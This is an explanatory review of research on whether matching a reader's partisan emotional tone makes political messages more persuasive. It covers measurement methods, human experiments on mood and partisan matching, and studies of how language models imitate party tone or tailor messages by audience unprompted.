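# Emotional tailoring by language models: does matching a reader's partisan tone persuade, and when is it manipulation?

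## What emotional tailoring is and how its effect is measured

Emotional tailoring means choosing the feelings a message expresses to suit what its author knows or guesses about the reader. Political campaigns have long done a rough version of this by hand. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do it separately for every reader. Experiments can test whether this changes more minds than sending everyone the same good message.

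Suppose a county is about to vote on replacing its lead water pipes (the county and its figures are invented). A campaigner might write this:

> About 6,000 homes in the county get their water through lead pipes. Replacing them would take five years and add $3 a month to the average bill. Please vote yes in May.

An angry version:

> Six thousand homes in this county still get their water through lead pipes. That is a disgrace. We could end it in five years for $3 a month on the average bill. Get angry, and vote yes in May.

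And a hopeful one:

> In five years every tap in this county could run free of lead. About 6,000 homes still get their water through lead pipes, and $3 a month on the average bill is enough to replace them all. Let's vote yes in May.

The versions have the same request, number of homes, schedule and price, but they differ in emotional register, meaning the mix and strength of feelings a text expresses, such as anger, fear, hope or pride. A campaign would be tailoring emotionally if it sent the angry version to one party's voters and the hopeful version to the other's, expecting each side to respond better to the version it received.

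Even here the separation is incomplete. "Disgrace" suggests that somebody is at fault, which the neutral version leaves open. Anger usually involves blaming someone, and fear involves seeing a danger, so a writer who intensifies either feeling tends to add a claim as well.

### Four things that change together

A campaigner could adapt the pipe message in other ways. They could change its moral values and appeal to fairness, if poorer streets have most of the lead, or to the purity of the county's water. Arguing for a policy from values that the audience's political side already holds is called moral reframing. They could also change which facts the message includes, by adding a finding about children's blood or leaving out the price. A message's information density is the number of checkable factual claims it contains. The campaigner could also change who seems to be speaking, by signing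 the leaflet "your Republican neighbors".

A message's tone, values, facts and apparent source can be varied separately, but researchers who write messages for different audiences often change several at once. For example, in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) showed 1,101 Americans adverts for the same fictional nonprofit, which worked to cut crime and improve relations between police and residents. In the liberal advert it offered services such as education to people with criminal records, in the conservative one it set up neighborhood watch groups, and in the neutral one it met community leaders to design local programs. The pictures also differed, and the text described the organization's goals in openly political language. If conservatives prefer the conservative advert, the cause could be the values, the program, the political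 language or the pictures. The design suits the study's purpose of comparing politically fitting messages with unfitting ones, but it cannot isolate the effect of tone.

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, came much closer to isolating the effect of emotion. They took English and German arguments, many from parliamentary debates, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rephrase them to add or remove emotion while keeping the meaning. Crowdworkers then rated how similar a sample of the rewrites were in content to the originals, where 4 meant the same claims with minor differences of detail and 5 meant identical content in a different tone. The average was 4.5 out of 5, so the rephrasing did change the content slightly. To measure emotion's effect, the researchers had people compare each version with a third argument on the same side of the issue. They didn't have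 people compare a text directly with its own rewrite, because raters might then simply apply their opinion about whether emotion belongs in an argument.

That experiment varied the strength of the emotion but did not match particular feelings to particular parties. No experiment seems to have matched only the emotional tone to the reader's party while keeping the argument the same. The evidence therefore comes from studies that changed more than tone, or something other than tone, and each study's relevance depends on what the researchers changed.

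### What a language model adds to older campaigning

Political campaigns have long fitted their messages to voters. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) traces the practice to 1828, when Andrew Jackson's campaign sent committee members through Ohio to learn voters' preferences and identities. In 1948, Harry Truman sent observers ahead of his campaign train to find out what worried people at each stop. By 1980, Ronald Reagan's team was using private polls to decide which of his positions to stress to which groups. Political microtargeting later extended the practice by using data about individuals to decide which political message each one receives. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a Dutch foundation that worked for more than 70 parties and combined polls with municipal data to locate likely supporters. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting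 firm that used Facebook data on millions of people to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election.

Campaigns also learned to test what they wrote. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements, about a dozen per campaign, on more than 500,000 respondents. Even with good data on voters, campaigns could send them only a limited number of versions, because somebody had to make each one.

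A language model removes most of that limit. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), a web application inserted each participant's answers about age, party and other attributes into the instructions for GPT-4, which wrote a new message of about 200 words on the spot. This produced thousands of unique messages. Each extra variant costs almost nothing, so a campaign no longer has to decide in advance which audiences get their own text.

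The model can also work without a questionnaire, because people's writing contains clues to their politics and mood. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey whose current version covers research up to October 2025, describes a system by Cima and colleagues that drafted replies to hostile users in political forums on Reddit. The system used the conversation and each user's posting history. A campaign using this method would not need to buy a database, although its guesses could be wrong.

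In a conversation, the tailoring can continue after the first message. The same survey describes a donation chatbot, built by Nezhad and colleagues, that switched between logical and emotional appeals according to the sentiment of the user's latest replies. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot that misjudges its reader can respond to signs of annoyance by trying another tone in its next message.

### How researchers measure persuasion

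The standard way to measure the effect is a randomized experiment. Researchers recruit a few thousand people and ask how strongly they support a policy, say from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to read one version of a message, to read a different version, or to join a control group that reads nothing or something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers the policy question again. Because assignment is random, the groups start out alike on average in age, party and stubbornness, so a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the messages. The control group shows how much answers would have changed anyway, for example because of a news story that day or second thoughts about the first answer.

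Most researchers take the second measurement within minutes, so a typical published effect is measured in people who have just finished reading. Some have contacted participants again weeks later, but Noels and colleagues note that this is rare.

Researchers usually report the result in percentage points. If support averages 58 in the group that read the message and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 points. The same average effect can result from everybody moving a little or a few people moving a lot. Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percent. Hackenburg and Margetts report an effect of six to eight points for their messages against stronger digital privacy rights, and elsewhere in the paper describe a rise of nearly 50 percent. Both figures can be correct if support starts in the teens.

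Not every questionnaire runs from 0 to 100, so researchers often convert their results to that scale. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* gives effects of 0.05 to 0.08 of a scale unit as 2.5 to 4 percentage points, which is right for a scale two units wide. Another common method is to express effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average. If it is 25 points, an effect of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations. This lets researchers compare studies that use different scales, but the figure depends on how much the participants disagreed to begin with. The same 5-point effect is more standard deviations in a group whose opinions were close together.

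Much research on tailoring measures how persuasive people think a message is, rather than measuring their opinions before and after they see it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a study of advertisements matched to personality, estimates how many extra people in 100,000 would be "persuaded" by counting those whose rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of a five-point scale. This counts people who thought well of the advertisement, but they may include someone who admires an advertisement for a party she will never vote for, or a loyal supporter whose opinion of the party was already as high as it could be.

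Chen and Eger also measured people's judgments, asking which text they found more convincing. Ratings and behavior can differ even within one study. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports an experiment in which people rated matched messages as more effective, but the effect on what they would pay was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. This problem is worse for emotional tailoring, because a message in the style of the reader's own side is likely to feel right to that reader, who may then rate it higher even if it doesn't persuade them.

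### The matching gap and the tailoring premium

Even when a study measures opinion change, the estimated effect of tailoring depends on which message the tailored one is compared with. A matched message is written for the reader's own group, a mismatched message for a different group, and a generic message for no particular group. In an invented example, the matched message raises support by 9 points relative to a control group, the generic message by 8 and the mismatched message by 5. The matched message's advantage is therefore 4 points over the mismatched message but 1 point over the generic one.

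$$\text{matching gap} = \text{matched} - \text{mismatched} = 9 - 5 = 4$$

$$\text{tailoring premium} = \text{matched} - \text{generic} = 9 - 8 = 1$$

A researcher who tested only matched and mismatched messages would report a 4-point advantage for matching, but three of those points come from the harm done by mismatched messages. Many readers would mistake all four points for the benefit of tailoring.

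A campaign deciding whether to tailor should look at the premium, because its real alternative is to send everyone the generic message, not to mismatch messages on purpose. Here tailoring adds one point over the generic message, which the campaign must weigh against the cost of the data and of checking all the variants. The gap matters to a psychologist who wants to know whether different groups respond to different things. It matters to the campaign mainly because it shows how much less a message persuades when it goes to the wrong party. If the campaign guesses a voter's party correctly with probability $p$, and every wrong guess means a mismatched message, the average effect of tailoring is $9p + 5(1-p)$. That equals the generic message's 8 points when $p$ is 0.75, so a campaign that guesses right less than three times in four would do better not to tailor.

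Real results can look like the invented ones. In the nonprofit experiment, the regression estimates of Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues imply that a strongly conservative reader's attitude to the organization was about 0.35 standard deviations better after the conservative advert than after the neutral one, and about 0.76 worse after the liberal advert. A strongly liberal reader's attitude was about 0.23 better after the liberal advert and about 1.33 worse after the conservative one. For both readers, most of the gap between the matched and mismatched adverts came from the mismatched advert's negative effect. Readers in the middle of the political scale liked both partisan adverts less than the neutral one. If a campaign has many such readers, the premium over its whole audience could be negative.

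Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern beyond one set of adverts. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, they pooled 702 experimental tests of messages matched to people's motives, and found larger effects where the comparison message conflicted with those motives. They also point out that a generic message usually fits a good part of the audience already, because its author writes it to suit the average person.

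The gap and the premium can have opposite signs. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 tailor messages to people's demographic and political attributes. Correctly targeted messages moved opinion by 4.83 points, wrongly targeted ones by 3.12 and untargeted ones by 6.20. The gap between correctly and wrongly targeted messages was therefore 1.71 points, and the premium over untargeted messages was −1.37, though neither difference was statistically significant.

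The measured advantage of tailoring also depends on how good the generic message is. Druckman describes an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues that first tested 26 messages on a policy and then compared three ways of choosing among them. On average, picking the best message for each type of person had about 70 percent more effect than sending everyone the single best one, and about 200 percent more than sending an arbitrary one. A weak generic message therefore makes tailoring look more effective, so a fair test compares tailoring with the best untailored message the campaign could have sent.

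Premiums are hard to measure because they are likely to be small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reviews meta-analyses of experiments that compared two versions of a message, and reaches the conclusion in its title. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two groups has a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of $\delta$ if each group has about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their answers. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the generic message's 8-point effect takes about 160 people per group, the 4-point gap about 600, and the 1-point premium 10,000. Asking everyone's opinion beforehand reduces the number needed. Even so, an experiment with a few hundred readers per group can easily show that a message works and that there is a matching gap, without showing whether tailoring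 added anything.

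## Matching feelings, values and party style in human-written messages

Psychologists began testing matched messages decades before language models could write them. Some studies varied the feeling a message expressed, and others varied its values or party style.

### Why a matching tone might persuade

A message in the reader's own register might work better for several reasons, and these lead to different expectations about partisan tone.

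One is similarity-persuasion, the hypothesis that a source persuades people more when they see it as similar to themselves. A voter who recognizes her own side's tone may assume the writer shares her party, and so like or trust the writer more. Tone would then signal the writer's party, so it should help most when nothing else reveals who is writing, and add little to a leaflet that the party has signed. It should also have little effect on someone who votes for a party without feeling that she belongs to it.

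Another explanation is that familiar phrases and feelings take less effort to process, and readers may mistake that ease for a sign that the text is right. If so, the signature matters less, and a text about water pipes that sounds like conservative radio should be somewhat more persuasive to regular listeners.

A familiar tone can also make a message seem relevant, so the reader pays closer attention. The matched tone should then make a sound case for replacing the pipes more persuasive and a poor one less so. Anger may have a similar effect whatever the reader's party, since Calanchini et al. (2016) found that people weigh the strength of an argument more carefully when its source looks angry.

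The last explanation is that emotions change what people expect to happen. Across four studies, *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) showed that sadness makes sad events seem more likely and anger makes angering events seem more likely. Earlier work had found only that bad moods make bad events in general seem more likely. If emotional appeals work this way, their tone has to match what the reader is feeling at the time, and party matters only to the extent that its members share a mood.

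Mismatched messages may need a separate explanation, because a reader who feels that a message goes against her may get irritated, think less of the source and argue back. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found such irritation in the first of their two 2025 experiments, in which 689 Americans imagined an offer to volunteer at a recycling facility. Some texts hinted at a drawback that threatened a particular reason for volunteering, such as social stigma for people who volunteer to please their friends. Others mentioned only general drawbacks. On a five-point scale of negative emotions such as anger and frustration, readers averaged 1.57 after the general version and 2.41 after a version that threatened one of their main reasons. If the wrong emotional tone has the same effect, a campaign that misjudges which tone suits a reader will provoke unintended anger at itself.

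### Matching a feeling to a mood

The best-known experiment on matching emotions to messages is DeSteno, Petty and colleagues' *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion* (2004). The researchers first made people sad or angry about something unrelated to the policy they would read about. Each person then read an appeal for the same policy that stressed either saddening or angering consequences. In the pipe campaign, a sad appeal might describe children who fall behind at school because of lead, and an angry one might describe officials who ignored failed water tests.

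Both sad and angry people supported the policy more after the appeal that matched their mood. This fits the earlier finding about likelihood. If sadness makes sad outcomes seem more probable, a policy that would prevent them seems more worthwhile.

However, *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding this crossover mainly among people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking hard. Among those with a low need for cognition, sad people supported the policy more than angry people did, whichever appeal they had read. That makes sense if the effect depends on weighing consequences, which people who skim don't do. This makes the effect less useful to campaigns, because most people probably skim political leaflets.

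The experiment also matched the appeal to a mood the researchers had just created. A campaign that knows a voter's party does not know her mood when the leaflet arrives, and that mood can change from day to day. The two appeals also listed different consequences, so they differed in argument as well as emotion.

Simulated readers may not reproduce the matching effect. Tak and colleagues adapted the experiment for Qwen3, a small open-weight language model, which they steered toward sadness or anger. The model rated the policy higher under sadness with either appeal, much like the people with a low need for cognition. A campaign that tested its emotional appeals on this model would have seen little sign of matching.

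Feelings can also favor particular policies, whatever the message, so the feeling has to suit the request as well as the reader. In the human studies that Tak and colleagues review, fear increased support for protective policies and anger increased support for punitive ones. Angry participants gave less to welfare recipients than people in a neutral mood, and sad participants gave more. A campaign for welfare spending could therefore lose support by sending angry messages to a party that it thinks prefers them.

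### Enthusiasm, fear and anger in politics

An older study of television advertisements came much closer to changing only the feeling. In *Striking a Responsive Chord*, Brader (2005) recruited 286 adults in Massachusetts during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor. They watched a local news program with a campaign advertisement in the break, believing the study was about what people learn from television news. Brader made the advertisements for the study, and in each comparison the narrator read the same script and only the pictures and music differed.

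The enthusiasm test used a script about how well things were going, played over either dull pictures of local buildings or warm pictures of children with uplifting music. The fear test used a script about how badly things were going, played over either the same dull pictures or grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use with tense music. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of adding the emotional pictures and music.

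| Outcome | Adding enthusiasm | Adding fear |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely intends to vote | +29 | +8 (not significant) |
| Same preference before and after | +16 | −8 (not significant) |
| Came over to the advertisement's candidate | −10 (not significant) | +26 |
| Remembered a related news story | −13 (not significant) | +21 |

Enthusiasm made people more eager to vote and more attached to their existing preference, including people who preferred the other candidate. Fear weakened existing preferences and persuaded people, and it led them to rely more on their views of the candidates' positions and character. In a later book on these experiments, Brader reports that politically informed citizens responded more to emotional appeals than less involved ones did.

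These results suggest a kind of emotional tailoring in which supporters get appeals to enthusiasm and everyone else gets appeals to fear. But Brader did not test sending different appeals to different groups. Such tailoring would also depend on voters' views of the candidate, whereas partisan tailoring depends on their party, and both candidates in this primary were Democrats.

The estimates are also imprecise, because each version of the advertisement had about 58 viewers. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a comparison of groups that small can reliably detect only a difference of about 26 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. Real effects of 5 or 10 points would usually have been missed, and the statistically significant results may be overestimates. Only 30 percent of participants could name a preferred candidate beforehand, so many of the preferences were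 weak. Brader warns that a burst of motivation from one advertisement is likely to fade.

Anger, which Brader's advertisements were not designed to cause, has since come to dominate American political talk online. In *Emotions and Policy Views*, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) collected 679,760 tweets about policy from the 762 users who most often retweeted the two parties' official accounts. Between 2013 and 2024, the share of tweets with emotional content rose from 40 to 85 percent. Anger now makes up nearly 90 percent of the emotional tweets from Republican-leaning users and 70 percent of those from Democratic-leaning users. These users are unusually devoted partisans, and ordinary voters may not sound like them. Still, a model told to copy each party's online style would probably produce angry text for both, and somewhat angrier text for Republicans.

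Angry tweets from the party accounts got 37 percent more retweets than neutral ones. That gives parties a reason to write them, but people can retweet something because they already agree with it.

In November 2024, Algan and colleagues tested whether emotions change policy views in a representative sample of 3,800 Americans. Some watched peaceful landscapes with calm music. Others watched a video that showed people trapped in California wildfires and partly blamed government corruption and corporate greed. Everyone then answered questions on subjects the videos had not discussed, such as trade, immigration and taxes. The wildfire video increased support for trade protection, tighter immigration rules and redistribution, while the landscapes had little effect on policy preferences. These results make it hard to call negative emotion one party's style, since it moved people toward some policies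 that the right favors and others that the left favors.

A second experiment compared the effects of fear and anger about climate change. The fear video showed people trapped by fires. The anger video added that the power company PG&E had started a fire by failing to replace worn hooks on its lines, and that the government had favored corporations. The anger video increased belief in human-caused climate change, support for climate policies and for redistributive versions of them, and willingness to do things like eat less meat. The fear video had no significant effect on any of these.

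This looks like the opposite of Brader's result, but Brader measured choices between two little-known candidates, not changes in opinion about carbon taxes, and had no anger condition to compare with fear. The anger video also contained claims about who was to blame, which the fear video lacked, so that information may explain some of the effect. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because belief in human causes of climate change also rose, and a worn hook on a power line is no evidence about why the climate is warming.

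People who want to persuade others tend to use emotion without being told to. Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018) found in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, using laboratory experiments and real-world data, that the intention to persuade makes people choose more emotional words. In one experiment, participants did this even where emotional appeals might backfire. A campaigner's generic message is therefore probably emotional already, so the tailoring premium measures what a campaign gains by choosing the emotion to suit the reader, beyond what it gains from using emotion at all.

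### Moral values and party style

Researchers have studied matching values more than matching tone. Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's values, usually ones such as fairness for liberals and purity for conservatives. Supporters of public health care, for example, might tell conservatives that untreated disease contaminates whole communities. Advocates of military spending might tell liberals that the army gives poor recruits a fair chance. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, whose 2015 experiments made the method widely known, found that reframed arguments generally persuaded political opponents better than arguments based on the values of the speaker's own side.

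Later results have been more mixed. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point to a 2013 study by Kidwell and colleagues in which supposedly mismatched messages did about as well as neutral ones, and sometimes better. In 2024, Luttrell and Trentadue found tentative signs that the wrong moral frame put liberals off, but no signs of this for conservatives. A likely reason is that the two sides share most of these values. Conservatives may care as much about fairness as about purity, so a fairness argument doesn't offend them.

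The same reasoning should apply to emotional tone. Democrats and Republicans both feel anger and hope, so a hopeful message is unlikely to strike either side as hostile. If tone works like moral values, a mismatched tone should do little harm, and matched messages should be only slightly more persuasive than mismatched ones.

The police-and-crime adverts described earlier, from Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, stated their politics outright, and the mismatched version did harm. Among conservatives, the matched advert clearly beat the others only for people who scored about 6.5 or more on a seven-point scale of conservatism. The mismatched advert also made people more inclined to act against the organization, for instance by discouraging a friend from volunteering. The harm from a partisan tone may therefore depend on whether readers recognize it as the other side's.

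Thompson's (2026) psychology dissertation, *But Their Emails!*, tested party style more directly. Thompson first analyzed emails and text messages from the 2024 presidential campaigns with software that counts types of words. Democratic messages, for example, were longer and used more words about thinking. Thompson then wrote new emails in the parties' typical styles, and 486 people rated how effective they were. Some emails matched the reader's party in both style and content, some matched it in neither, and the rest matched it in only one.

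Democrats rated emails with their own party's style and content highest and those with the other party's style and content lowest, as matching would predict. Republicans gave their highest ratings to emails with the other party's style and content. Thompson's explanation is that the emails had no party labels, so readers could judge the policies without thinking about their own side.

Both groups seem to have preferred the Democratic email, since that is the other party's email for a Republican. Perhaps it was better written, or its policies were more popular. Either way, a campaign that matched its style to each reader's party would have sent Republicans the email they liked less. The study measured ratings, so it does not show which email would have changed anyone's mind. It does count against the idea that party style works as a badge even without a label, at least for Republicans.

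### Average effects, and where similarity fails

Single experiments point in several directions, so the average over many of them is useful. The 2022 meta-analysis of messages matched to people's motives, by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, combined results from 206,482 people. Some of the messages were emotional appeals for people who tend to rely on their feelings. The average advantage of a matched message was a correlation of $r = 0.20$. Correlations can be converted to standard deviations with

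$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}},$$

which gives about 0.4 standard deviations.

Matching messages to people's motives had an average effect of $r = 0.30$ (0.63 standard deviations) compared with messages that conflicted with those motives, and $r = 0.17$ (0.35 standard deviations) compared with generic messages. The second figure is closer to what tailoring adds, and it is still large. With a standard deviation of 25 points, it would be almost 9 points on a 100-point scale.

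A political campaign shouldn't expect an effect that large. College and university students made up the sample in 64 percent of the studies, and the technique did better at selling consumer products than at changing health behavior. The main estimate for what people later said they had done was only $r = 0.08$. The authors found little sign overall that unpublished failures had inflated the average. However, in studies that crossed types of message with types of reader, which is the design a test of partisan matching would normally use, many of the estimates were only just statistically significant, which can be a sign of selective reporting.

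Results also varied widely. The authors would expect 95 percent of effects to fall between $r = -0.38$ and $r = 0.66$. They estimate that about half of all matching effects are 0.20 or higher, and that about one in ten is −0.20 or lower, meaning the matched message did noticeably worse. A campaign that relies on the average without testing its own messages could get one of these negative effects.

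The effect of matching also depends on how the persuader identifies the reader's motives. When researchers inferred people's motives from a group they belonged to, as a campaign does when it relies on party, the average effect was $r = 0.14$. When they measured the motives directly, it was 0.17, a difference small enough to be chance. When they created the motive just before the message, it was 0.22, significantly higher than either. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues suggest that matching may work better on a person's state at that moment than on lasting traits. This agrees with the experiment on sadness and anger and suggests that party is a weak guide to which feeling will work.

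Making messages similar to their readers has persuaded less than matching them to readers' motives. Earlier meta-analyses, mostly of health campaigns, covered messages tailored to people's demographic traits, such as age and race, or to their beliefs about health. They generally found average effects between $r = 0.06$ and $r = 0.10$. These studies tailored more than who the message seemed to come from, so they test only indirectly whether people are persuaded by sources similar to themselves, but they give little reason to expect a large effect from sounding like the reader.

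Similarity can also backfire when a message appeals to an identity the reader doesn't value. Messages tailored to race or ethnicity work less well on people who have become more comfortable in other groups. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues (2025) give the example of addressing a separatist as a citizen of the country she wants to leave. Party registration can mislead campaigns in the same way. A campaign trying to match a registered Republican would send her the party's angry version of a message, even if she has come to dislike how her party talks.

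## How well language models reproduce a party's emotional tone

A campaign can tailor messages by emotion only if its language model can write in the emotional tone the campaign requests. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 36 models by comparing tweets the models wrote with those of American liberals and conservatives. The models are now old, and the best known is GPT-3.5, which ran the first version of ChatGPT. The method is still worth examining in detail because it reduces "sounding like a party" to a number, which can mislead.

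### Computing affective alignment

Affective alignment is how closely the emotional and moral tone of a model's text matches that of a given group. It is separate from agreement on policy. He et al. illustrate this with two messages in favor of masks, one praising them as a badge of honor and the other grieving over lives lost without them.

The researchers started with about 9 million tweets on COVID-19 and 12 million on abortion. They inferred each user's politics from the news sites the user linked to, so someone who mostly shared left-leaning outlets counted as liberal. They sorted the tweets into narrow topics, such as mask mandates or fetal rights, and had every model write 2,000 tweets on each topic. Some prompts named only the topic, while others asked for a liberal or a conservative viewpoint.

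A classifier, a smaller program that labels text, then scored every tweet for 11 emotions, including anger, disgust, fear, joy and optimism. The average scores formed an emotional profile of each political side and each model on the topic. A second classifier did the same for moral sentiments such as care, fairness and loyalty, with similar results.

Some emotions resemble each other, so a model that expresses love where people express joy should lose less than one that expresses sadness. To allow for this, the researchers used Plutchik's wheel, a diagram that arranges emotions in a circle. If two emotions sit at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, their proximity is

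$$A_{ij} = \left|\,1 - \frac{|\theta_i - \theta_j|}{\pi}\,\right|,$$

which is 0.875 for joy and love and 0 for joy and sadness. Multiplying a profile by the table of proximities spreads each emotion's score partly onto the others, and most of all onto its neighbors.

The last step compares the model's adjusted profile $P$ with the human one $Q$. The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how far each profile lies from $M$, the average of the two:

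$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no emotion in common. Affective alignment is $1-\mathrm{JSD}$, averaged over all topics.

In an invented example, one party's tweets are 60 percent anger and 40 percent optimism, and a model's are 20 percent anger and 80 percent optimism. Their alignment is 0.65 without the wheel and 0.86 with it, once the adjusted profiles are rescaled to add up to 1. The score rises partly because both adjusted profiles cover all 11 emotions, and partly because the wheel puts anger fairly close to optimism (a proximity of 0.625). The wheel puts anger directly opposite fear (a proximity of 0), so a model that turns a party's anger into optimism loses less alignment than one that turns it into fear, though many readers would find the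 optimistic version stranger.

### Further from both parties than they are from each other

As a baseline for the score of 0.86, He and colleagues used the alignment between liberals' and conservatives' own tweets. Nearly all the models matched each side less closely than the two sides matched each other. By this measure, a campaign that wanted to sound like conservatives on mask mandates would usually have come closer by copying liberals than by using one of these models.

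On mask mandates, text from GPT-3.5 and a version of Meta's Llama 2 showed much less anger and disgust, and much more optimism, than text from people on either side. GPT-3.5 was among the worst matches of all the models tested. The researchers suspect that companies train models to sound optimistic because it seems safer.

Asking for a party's viewpoint helped somewhat. On COVID-19, it brought 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, closer to the group they were supposed to imitate. But in those models, asking for either viewpoint improved the match with both groups, so the request seems to have made the text sound more political in general. Nearly all the models stayed below the baseline. They also stayed closer to liberals than to conservatives on COVID-19, by about the same margin as before. On abortion, neither side had a significant advantage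 to begin with.

Asking for a conservative viewpoint brought the models' emotional tone closer to that of real tweets than asking for a liberal one did, mainly by adding negative emotion. The researchers take this as a sign that the models associate conservatives with negative feelings. Real tweets from both sides expressed a lot of negative emotion, so the stereotype happened to make the text more realistic.

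Affective alignment compares the emotional tone of a model's text with that of partisans' own writing. Even a perfect score would not show whether the text persuades readers, which is a campaign's main question, because people who write angry tweets may not be persuaded by angry leaflets.

### Labels give weak imitations, and examples give caricatures

Newer tests give models more information than a party label. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to political tweets in place of 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US election. One version of the prompt gave only a score for the user's political leaning, and the other gave the user's profile text and 30 past tweets.

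When DeepSeek imitated Republican-leaning users given only the score, about 45 percent of its replies supported their side. With past tweets, that rose to 95 percent, but the replies became caricatures. Only about 4 percent of the real tweets contained a hashtag and 13 percent an emoji, whereas Mistral's models used them in about half of their replies. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in people's. Google's models also wrote more toxic replies than the real users did. Nudo and colleagues found that the models exaggerated when imitating either side, but more so when imitating the right.

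Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested how well nine open-weight models imitate users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. They trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from real ones. Giving the models a written description of the user barely changed the classifier's accuracy, but giving them either ten of the user's past replies or relevant older posts made the imitations harder to spot. Even when the researchers picked the most human-looking of 20 attempts, the classifier was still right about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Toxicity and emotional words were among the clues that remained.

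They also found that, among the 20 attempts, the one that looked most human was rarely the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply. The same attempt met both criteria 5 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. This is awkward for a campaign, which needs to change a message's tone without changing its meaning.

Most of the models that Pagan and colleagues tested were small, and the strongest models of late 2026 may imitate people better. In their test, though, a model with 70 billion parameters did no better than much smaller ones. A classifier can also detect differences that no reader would notice, and readers often can't tell which party a model is imitating.

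When models play partisans without a real person to copy, their emotional tone follows a stereotype. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found more anger and disgust in political posts by simulated conservative social media users, and more joy in those by simulated liberals. But anger dominated on both sides in the tweets Algan and colleagues collected from devoted partisans, so a joyful tone would not match that of the most devoted Democrats.

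Switching to another company's model may not fix this. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) examined word associations inside eight models as they took on liberal and conservative personas. For example, "collective" was closely associated with "strong" and "good" under the liberal persona but not under the conservative one. The differences between the two personas were very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Word associations are only indirect evidence about tone, but the results suggest that different models represent each party in similar ways.

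Emotion can also affect a model's political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues strengthened the internal patterns for different emotions in a small Mistral model while it answered a German voter questionnaire. Its answers on individual policies moved left with positive emotions and right with negative ones, but its ranking of the parties held steady. If larger models behave the same way, asking for an angrier leaflet could also slightly change its argument.

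### Tailoring that nobody requested

In all these tests, the researchers asked for an imitation. A model may also change its style without being asked, because the prompt mentions who the reader is. In either case, the tailoring can rest on a stereotype that is wrong about the group or doesn't fit the individual reader.

The usual way to detect unrequested tailoring is a paired-prompt audit. The auditor writes a request, makes a copy that differs in one label, sends both to the model and measures how the outputs differ. Models give varied answers even to identical prompts, so the auditor averages the differences over many pairs to separate the label's effect from random variation.

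Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, carried out a large audit of this kind. One of their 150 requests for personal messages was for a note persuading "my female coworker" to swap lunch shifts, and its twin said "my male coworker". Another 150 asked for political arguments, such as a case for lowering the voting age, aimed at a female or a male audience. A separate model, GPT-4o, compared the two texts in each pair on 19 features of persuasive language and scored each difference from −3 to 3. It judged every pair twice, in both orders, in case it favored whichever text came first. If the scores were $\epsilon_a$ in one order and $\epsilon_b$ in the other, the pair's score was

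$$\epsilon = \tfrac12(\epsilon_a - \epsilon_b),$$

and the average of $\epsilon$ over all pairs gave the effect of the label on that feature.

All 13 models wrote differently for women and men. Texts for women were more affectionate and polite and appealed more to emotion, while those for men were more direct and used more logic. For example, Llama 3.3 wrote a pair of messages inviting a sibling to join in learning a language. The brother's version described a new language as a possible "game-changer" for careers and travel, and the sister's mentioned quality time together.

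The same pattern appeared when human readers or a second model did the judging, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge. Replacing words like "woman" with neutral ones barely changed the scores. The evidence from the political half of the study is thinner, because three of the newest models, including GPT-5, refused so many requests that Pauli and colleagues dropped them from it. The pattern also held for answers in 15 languages besides English, but GPT-5-mini was the only model tested in those languages.

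The personal messages in this audit are better evidence of unrequested tailoring than the prompts that specify an audience. "Write for a female audience" can reasonably be read as a request to adapt the text, but a coworker's sex has nothing to do with swapping lunch shifts.

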